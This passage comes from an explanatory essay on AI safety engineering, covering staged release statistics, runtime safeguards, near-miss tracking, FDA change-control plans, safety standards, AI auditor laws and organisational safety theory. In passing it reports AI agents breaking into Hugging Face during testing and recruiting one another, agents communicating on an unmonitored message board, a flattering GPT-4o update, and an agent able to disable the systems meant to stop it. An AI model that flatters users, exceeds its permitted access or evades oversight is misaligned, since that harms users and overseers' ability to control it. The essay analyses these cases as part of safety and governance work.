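1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

In a stage of 25,000 sessions, the chance is about 99 per cent, and the developer should expect some five failures.

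These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If monitoring recognises only one in five, the developer sees a failure once in 25,000 sessions, and the chance of seeing any in the larger stage falls to

1 − (1 − 1/25,000)²⁵˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 75,000 sessions. Those would contain 15 failures on average, and the monitoring would miss 12 of them. Better monitoring is therefore often more useful than a longer stage. A developer can estimate how many failures the monitoring misses by having people read a random sample of sessions in full.

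Before a stage begins, the developer should decide what results would stop it. If one failure in 25,000 sessions is acceptable, the rule might be to stop if a 25,000-session stage produces three or more. A system that just meets the standard would trigger this rule by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and the faulty system would trigger it about 88 per cent of the time. If monitoring recognises only one failure in five, the faulty system would also trigger it only about 8 per cent of the time. For a failure that could kill someone, the rule would have to be to stop after one failure or near miss. People who have worked towards a release for months can usually find a reason why the third failure doesn't count, and writing down the limit beforehand makes that harder. OpenAI had no such rule for its testers' unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

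How fast to widen a release depends on how much harm the next stage could do. After *n* sessions without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. A system failing at that rate would fail 30 times if the next stage were ten times larger (3/*n* × 10*n*), and six times if it were twice as large. Doubling is safer but slow, because going from 1,000 sessions to a million takes ten doublings.

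Early users may not represent later ones. Volunteers and employees tend to be more patient and better informed than the public, so a random selection of users is better once the system is past its first trials. Some harms appear only after a stage has ended. For example, a shop may not discover that a refund was wrong until it checks its accounts. Other harms appear only when many copies of the system run at once. The number of robotaxis waiting at dead traffic lights overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers, a problem that a trial with ten cars would not have revealed.

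Throughout a staged release, the developer needs to be able to roll back, or return users to the previous version. That version has to be ready to run and still work with the databases and tools around it. Rolling back protects future sessions but does not recover money an agent has paid out or emails it has sent. A company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) cannot roll back, because it does not control the copies.

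### Safeguards while the system runs

Some faults will remain after every stage, so engineers add safeguards that act during use, such as limits on where and when the system operates. These limits are most reliable when a simple mechanism can check them. A map and a satellite position are enough to keep a robotaxi off the freeway, and a payment service can refuse any amount above $200. A rule against giving medical advice is much less reliable because the system must first recognise a medical question. The National Academies consider it nearly impossible to develop meaningful safety metrics for a learned model that cannot detect when it has left its design domain.

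An independent check can override the learned part. A radar that triggers the brakes for any solid object ahead doesn't need to know what the object is. If a camera system misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times and the radar misses one obstacle in 100, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 times, provided that their failures are independent. Now suppose that half of the camera's misses happen in heavy rain, and the radar misses half of the obstacles in that rain. The combined rate becomes

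1/1,000 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 1/4,000,

about 25 times worse.

A check can fail in other ways too. Engineers may weaken it to reduce false alarms, as Uber's did when they added a one-second delay before emergency braking. A check that evaluates each action separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. The fallback action may also be dangerous, as when a Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

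Handing over to a person works if that person is attentive, understands the situation and has time to act. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds, so a driver who takes that long to look up and take the wheel can do little to prevent a crash. Remote workers have more time, since the car usually waits for them, but they can give wrong answers, and there may be too few of them. If 4,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour, and the requests are spread evenly over the hour, about 33 workers can handle them. If all the requests come within the same ten minutes, the company needs 200 workers.

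### Near misses and continual redesign

Safeguards also decay. Dietterich builds on Leveson's view of safety as control. In his account, the controller includes the driver and the software, but also the team that updates the system, the company's managers, regulators and elected officials. They have to detect and compensate for disturbances, including new kinds of object on the road, budget cuts and staff reductions. He warns that systems tend to move towards the limits of safe operation. Uber's decision to put one person instead of two in each test car fits this description.

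Dietterich recommends that organisations count anomalies and near misses and treat the counts as key performance indicators, so that they notice the drift before someone is hurt. Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. If the failure occurs once in 5,000 sessions and a near miss once in 500, a stage of 1,000 sessions has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one near miss, compared with 18 per cent for the failure itself. Counting near misses helps only if they have the same causes as the failure. The count can also rise because people have become better at spotting near misses, and a manager who rewards a falling count will encourage staff to stop reporting them.

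For known hazards, designers can define a safety margin around the dangerous state and record each time the system enters that margin. A car might record every emergency stop and every pass too close to a cyclist. Dietterich adds a kind of near miss that such records leave out. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and it does so only because a pedestrian jumps out of the way. The car's log would show no problem. Finding these cases requires calculating what would have happened otherwise. Dietterich thinks the mathematics of causation provides a basis for this, but that AI researchers still have to develop the methods. Software agents have similar near misses, such as when a customer spots and corrects an error in an agent's reply and the session looks like a success.

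Once the signals show a new hazard, someone has to change the design. A system optimised for cost and weight against known hazards tends to resist those hazards but be fragile against others. Dietterich therefore wants the design process to stay "on standby" after release, so that engineers can revisit an earlier choice and take a different path. For example, the refund shop might have considered and rejected human approval for certain products. If false complaints surge, it can adopt that option in a day, provided it has kept the analysis, the test data and someone who understands them.

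Dietterich offers this as a direction for research. He is less hopeful about general-purpose AI because it could cause a very wide range of harms, new technology keeps changing what it can do, and the companies and regulators that should act as its controller are, in his view, poorly developed for the task.

### Controlling changes

Each redesign weakens the evidence gathered so far, because an updated model is partly a new system, even if it has the same name and purpose. In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to one function does not affect the others. But retraining adjusts a neural network's shared parameters, so its behaviour can change on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. The National Academies add that small changes to the data, configuration or surroundings can have very large effects.

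Regression testing is the usual precaution. Engineers keep a collection of test cases, run the old and new versions on all of them, and look for cases that only the old version passes. Suppose the old version of a car's driving software passes 9,500 of 10,000 cases and the new one passes 9,550. The new version may have fixed 200 cases and broken 150. If most of those 150 involve stopped school buses, the update makes the car more dangerous despite the higher score. With language models, engineers need to run each case several times.

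Like other tests built from past failures, a regression suite can miss new kinds of failure. It also becomes less informative with reuse, because developers who run the same tests before every release gradually fit the system to them. In its guidance, the FDA asks device makers to explain how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first issued in December 2024, explains how makers of AI medical devices can have changes approved in advance. Along with the device, a maker can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

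According to the 2024 text, the maker should set the pass marks in advance, and should record and withhold any update that fails them. The maker should also compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, because small losses could add up if it were compared only with the latest. For example, if each update is allowed to detect one percentage point less disease than the version before it, a device that starts by detecting 90 per cent of cases could pass five comparisons in a row and fall to 85 per cent.

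FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on these plans, gives the example of an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. The maker's plan allows retraining for speed as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan did not mention that change. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an actual case, an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

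Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The researchers who conducted the study could not identify the barriers. One may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying for authorisation, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a serious limit for innovative devices. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

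A device can also get worse without being changed, if its patients or its hospital's equipment change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, since that is not a reportable event. The FDA expects makers with a change control plan to monitor performance over time, but 95 per cent of devices have no such plan.

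The method would transfer only partly to chatbots. It suits a specific change with a measurable pass criterion, such as a faster version of a model that should behave the same way. But a new generation of a general-purpose model changes many abilities at once, often in ways its developer discovers only afterwards.

### Which harms a developer can learn from

All of these practices allow some failures in order to prevent more. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should handle AI's risks largely in this way. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and demand reliability before they hand over consequential work. That would leave time to find and correct problems. They favour resilience over trying to prevent danger by keeping powerful models in a few hands, which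 they think would create single points of failure.

Critics answer that some harms are too severe to learn about by letting them happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from the error. A milder version of this argument applies to any harm so severe that one occurrence is unacceptable. In the 25,000-session stage above, the developer finds the fault after about five failures, which is acceptable if each is a wrong refund but not if each is an epidemic.

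Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works for harms that are limited in size, quickly visible and possible to stop. Wrong refunds, faulty code and flattering answers mostly meet these conditions. The approach also works for driverless cars, with more precautions. A crash can kill, but it involves few people, and the operator can take the whole fleet off the road the same day. Companies have a duty to use safety drivers, expand slowly and accept outside checks, because pedestrians did not volunteer for the trial.

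Staged release can miss harms that develop slowly. Clinicians who lose skills by relying on software, or users who become dependent on a chatbot, may show no sign of it during a stage that lasts a few weeks. The damage is usually small enough to learn from, but only if someone follows the users for years and compares them with people who don't use the system.

The critics are right about harms that are very large, spread before anyone can react or cannot be reversed. The clearest example is an AI system helping someone make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Another is an agent that can disable the systems meant to stop it. For these harms, the evidence has to come before release, from tests, containment and near misses. Resilience still reduces the damage, for instance by speeding up vaccine production, but it cannot justify accepting the risk.

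Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely such harms are and how quickly AI will spread. The evidence so far is mixed. Hospitals took up AI slowly enough for researchers to find the weaknesses of the first Epic model, although it was already in wide use by then. The flattering GPT-4o update, however, reached ChatGPT's users within two days. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to a tool and reorganising work around it, and the second is still much slower. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face from agents that broke into it while their developer was still testing them.

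## Building a profession: training, standards, auditors and duties

Hazard analyses, safety cases and stop rules need people who know how to carry them out and who can delay a release when the results are bad. In 2025, the National Academies concluded that putting machine learning safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline". They want machine learning researchers to think about whole systems, and safety engineers to accept that learned components differ from the ones they are used to.

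Researchers would have to change what they optimise. The National Academies propose benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and give each one a severity. A model would have to keep the risk below a set limit across a range of scenario mixes. For example, if a car's mistakes cause 1 unit of harm on an open road and 100 units when children are crossing, and children are crossing in 1 to 5 per cent of scenes, the risk would have to stay below the limit throughout that range.

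| | Fails on open road | Fails with children | Average error, 5% children | Risk, 5% children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.051 |
| Model B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.30% | 0.013 |

Model A would score higher than model B on an ordinary accuracy test, but it is about four times as dangerous. With a limit of 0.02, only model B would pass at every mix in the range.

Safety engineers would have to treat data as part of the design and state what the data must cover before anyone collects them. They would also need new tools, such as methods that show which part of a picture led to a decision. These methods could reveal that a network recognises bears by the snow behind them, but they still take a lot of work to use.

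A discipline becomes a profession when its members share a body of knowledge, learn it through recognised training and prove their competence. They must also put their duty to the public above their employer's wishes and be independent enough to act on that duty. The AI field has all of these features in an early form.

### What the standards contain

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, was the first international document on functional safety and AI. It sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function, and the technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I, which might include a small decision tree that a person can read. Existing standards do not fully fit Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and find methods to make up for the gap. Nobody knows of such methods for Class III, which would probably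 include a language model that controls an emergency stop.

The document is an ISO technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it or violate it. The committee that wrote it began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more demanding but covers only road vehicles. It builds on two older car standards, one for malfunctions and one for systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle. They specify and check the training data, argue that the evidence is sufficient, and keep monitoring the component on the road. This is close to what the National Academies asked for. But a PAS, or publicly available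 specification, is provisional, and ISO has to replace or withdraw it within six years.

Chatbots and general-purpose agents have no equivalent. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, but the standard covers the company's procedures, not the safety of its model.

Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who question the usefulness of some established hazard analysis methods, because little research has examined how professionals use them. A new profession that adopted these methods would have the same gap in its evidence.

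### Training and tests of competence

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University leads an American initiative "to define a professional discipline for AI engineering", as Martelaro and colleagues describe it. It began with money from the US intelligence services and has concentrated on making AI systems human-centred, scalable, and robust and secure. The university now offers master's degrees in AI engineering.

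The University of York, which developed the AMLAS method, has taught safety-critical systems engineering for decades. In 2024 it opened a doctoral centre for safe AI that plans to train about 60 researchers. The British government estimated that year that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance, services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. York plans to train only about one researcher for every nine of those firms, and many of the graduates will presumably work elsewhere.

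Nobody can easily tell which of those firms are competent. In September 2025, the government published a roadmap for turning AI assurance into a profession. It planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information assessors need from developers. Certificates for individuals would come later. The order makes sense, since an examiner has to know which skills to test. But a code of ethics and a list of skills do not show that someone can find a fault in a model.

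Some people already hold AI certificates, such as the one in AI governance that the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) launched in 2024. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, cites an IAPP survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries. About half of those working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. The essay concludes that paperwork skills are spreading faster than technical ones. The survey supports this only loosely, because it recorded people's departments rather than their skills.

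The essay's main argument is that organisations that use AI need their own safety experts, because they see conditions the developer cannot. It cites American banking guidance from 2011, which calls for banks to have informed people "challenge" any model they rely on, even one bought from someone else. The Thai eye clinics and the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model support this argument, because the weaknesses appeared only with their own patients. The argument applies less well to a small company that rents a language model. Such a company can check its own refunds but could hardly hire someone to study the model's internals.

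### Laws and promises about auditors

Between July and September 2026, two US states passed laws on AI auditors without waiting for the training programmes. In the same period, the largest developers made promises about outside checks.

| Measure | What it involves | Binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | 2028 |
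| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before checking compliance with state law | Yes | 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Approved organisations can assess AI systems | No | 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies accept internal controls and outside checks | No | September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company | No | Promised in September 2026 |

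The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety" and no financial interest in the developer. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Fines for breaking the law's main duties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may matter more.

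The audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that auditors will also have to assess judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. But the developer writes the framework and sets its thresholds, so if it chose a lax threshold and kept to it, an auditor could criticise the threshold but might still have to report substantial compliance. UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, has a similar limit.

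An auditor also needs experience that few people have. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the developers or have recently left them, so it is hard to find someone both competent and independent.

California's AB 1405, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), addresses this conflict by barring auditors from checking their own work. An audit firm cannot assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area of the company within the past 12 months. Auditors cannot negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but these rules do not stop them from taking one the day after it ends. The audit report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor was given,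 which would help outsiders tell whether a clean report came from an auditor who saw everything or one who saw very little.

The law is much weaker on competence. Auditors can register without an examination or licence. Applicants list any certificates they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words and explain their procedures. They must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but often there will be none. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It can remove auditors who break the rules, but it would struggle to identify a firm that honestly follows a poor method.

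Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which Senator McNerney's office says will have to show suitable expertise. How well that requirement works will depend on what the state accepts as expertise.

AI companies have made promises that could bring auditors closer to the work. At the White House on 29 September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Earlier that month, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might have noticed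 that OpenAI's agents were using a message board in May. But the company can still decide what the evaluator sees, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The company being audited also usually chooses and pays these auditors. The Illinois ban on payment by results stops the crudest pressure, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors or by limiting how many years in a row one firm can audit the same company.

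### The attempt to license software engineers

Software engineers argued about these questions a generation ago. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The following year, the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, opposed licensing, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

An ACM task force under John Knight and Nancy Leveson considered licences for work on safety-critical software, where the case for them is strongest, and also rejected them. It found no agreed body of knowledge that, once mastered, would make someone a safe practitioner, so a licence would give the public false confidence. The existing American examinations also tested subjects such as heat and structures, which a good software engineer might never have studied.

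Other engineers persisted, and in 2013 the national council of licensing boards introduced an examination in software engineering. Only 81 people took it in five sittings. The council last held the exam in April 2019.

Opponents of licensing can fairly point to this as a warning. But few engineers took the examination mainly because the licence was of little use. Most American states let engineers work on their employer's products without one, and customers rarely asked for it. The low numbers don't mean that the examination failed to measure competence. An AI licence would probably attract few candidates too, unless the law reserved some work, such as signing a safety case, for people who held it.

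Supporters of early duties reply that the public cannot always wait for the science. David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering who backed licensing in Canada, thought that engineers already knew enough to set a minimum standard. Leveson herself has described an older example, in which the US Congress acted on steamboat boiler explosions before anyone fully understood their cause. In 1852, it required boiler tests, inspections and licences for the engineers who ran the boilers.

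A boiler inspector could pump water into a boiler at high pressure and see whether it held, but AI auditors have no test that works as well. The case for imposing duties on auditors now is therefore strongest for duties that can be checked without special theory. Anyone can establish whether an auditor worked for the audited company last year, kept the records or disclosed what was missing. AB 1405 consists largely of such duties. A licence meant to certify skill in judging advanced models would be much harder to justify today.

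The California Chamber of Commerce objected even to the register. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing on an earlier draft, the Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She feared that a register would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The ACM makes essentially the same argument, but the Chamber's members may have to pay for the audits. The state's notice that it endorses no auditor partly addresses the Chamber's objection, if customers read it.

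### A duty that outranks the employer

American professional engineers must put public safety first. If their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. Engineers who sign a dangerous plan can lose their licence, which gives them a reason to refuse and an argument to use with their manager.

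A gas disaster near Boston in 2018 shows what a licensed engineer's signature can add. Workers replaced an old gas main but left the pressure sensors connected to it. As the pressure in the disused pipe fell, the control system pumped more and more gas into the new one. Fires and explosions damaged more than 100 buildings and killed a young man. Massachusetts had not required a licensed engineer to approve plans for such work. The NTSB urged the state to require this, and it soon did. A licensed engineer might not have noticed the sensors, but would have been personally responsible for checking.

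AI developers' staff have no comparable duty to report dangers, but Illinois gives some of them a right to do so. Morrison Foerster explains that the law protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. These measures help employees who have already decided to speak up. A duty would do more to move reluctant employees because it makes silence risky too. The protection also covers only the specialists, so a programmer who notices a danger might not be covered.

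A professional duty might lead engineers who may lose their livelihood over a bad judgement to refuse every release or stop writing down their doubts, much as some companies avoid recording incidents. Established professions limit this by judging members on whether they acted with reasonable care rather than on whether harm followed. A disciplinary board would need some agreement on what reasonable care involves in AI work to apply the same test.

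### Who would belong

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether theirs is an engineering field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's main projects have in common and whether it helps reduce harm. In their view, the engineering definition fails both tests. It would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, as well as many proposed laws. Funders and politicians who adopted it would neglect useful work just because it did not look like engineering. Companies could also claim to take safety seriously while ignoring the research the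 definition excluded.

Defining AI safety by its aim makes sense for research, since a proposal to limit the use of a dangerous model might prevent more harm than a better test would. But no single qualification could cover a field that includes bias in hiring software, the theory of power-seeking and the braking distance of a lorry. In medicine, epidemiologists and economists help to prevent disease without a licence, while only doctors can prescribe or operate. AI safety could likewise remain a wide field of research with a small licensed profession inside it.

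Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that harms from autonomous agents have no counterpart in traditional safety engineering. The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports this view. Agents that recruit one another are new, but accident investigators would recognize the missed warnings, the unmonitored test and the repair that removed the evidence.

Many system-safety engineers have nearly the opposite complaint. They see AI developers repeating mistakes that aviation and nuclear power have already learned from, and relying on tests where other industries would require a full safety argument. Some also admit that their colleagues underestimate how new the problem of controlling an advanced model is. The distrust can begin inside a single company. A systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers might withhold details from the safety team because they did not consider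 it "technical enough". A safety team that doesn't know about a part cannot identify its dangerous interactions with other parts.

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should work like aviation or nuclear power, with layers of redundant safeguards so that an ordinary human mistake does not lead to disaster. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He blamed the recent incidents on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He does not expect engineering methods to solve everything, because he thinks the industry has not even defined alignment.

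### Whether a good organisation is enough

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether layers of safeguards and good management can make a dangerous technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, and the systems are tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. A nuclear power station has both properties, while a university has complicated interactions but plenty of slack, and a dam has little slack but is easy to understand.

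Perrow argues that extra safeguards can make a system less safe because they add parts that can interact. Engineers installed metal plates in the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a late safety measure. In 1966, one plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Layers of safeguards can also make people careless, because each person assumes that someone else will catch any mistakes.

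High reliability theory began with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who wondered why some hazardous organisations had so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and reported their own mistakes, and, in an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most. For example, even a junior sailor on a carrier can stop a landing if the deck is not clear.

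The evidence for both theories is weak. Perrow started from accidents, and his theory is hard to disprove because a system without an accident may not have had one yet. The Berkeley group studied only organisations with good records. It would have missed any with the same habits and bad records, so it could not show that the habits caused the good records.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, which were handled by some of the world's most careful organisations. He found more near misses than high reliability theory would suggest. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. A test tape simulating an attack had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon. No single person had been reckless, and the warning was recognised as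 false only after no explosion occurred.

AI laboratories have many of the features that worried Perrow, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. They also lack some of the conditions that helped the organisations in the Berkeley studies. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same landing thousands of times with planes that change slowly, and it soon finds out when something has gone wrong. An AI company replaces its models every few months, so its staff have little time to learn how one behaves before the next arrives.

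Some of the habits would still transfer. Under a carrier's rules, any tester who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o could have stopped its release until someone had investigated those doubts. Each stop would delay a release by a few days, and most of the alarms would probably be false, but such delays seem reasonable for a model that half a billion people use.

Leveson and several colleagues have criticised both theories, objecting that the Berkeley group confused reliability with safety and that Perrow treated complexity as a fact of nature when engineers often choose it. A laboratory can run fewer agents at once, keep them on separate machines and wait for an investigation before it restarts a test. These measures slow the work, so someone must be able to insist on them when a manager with a deadline objects. The Illinois law protects a safety specialist who reports a catastrophic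 danger, but does not give them the power to stop the test.
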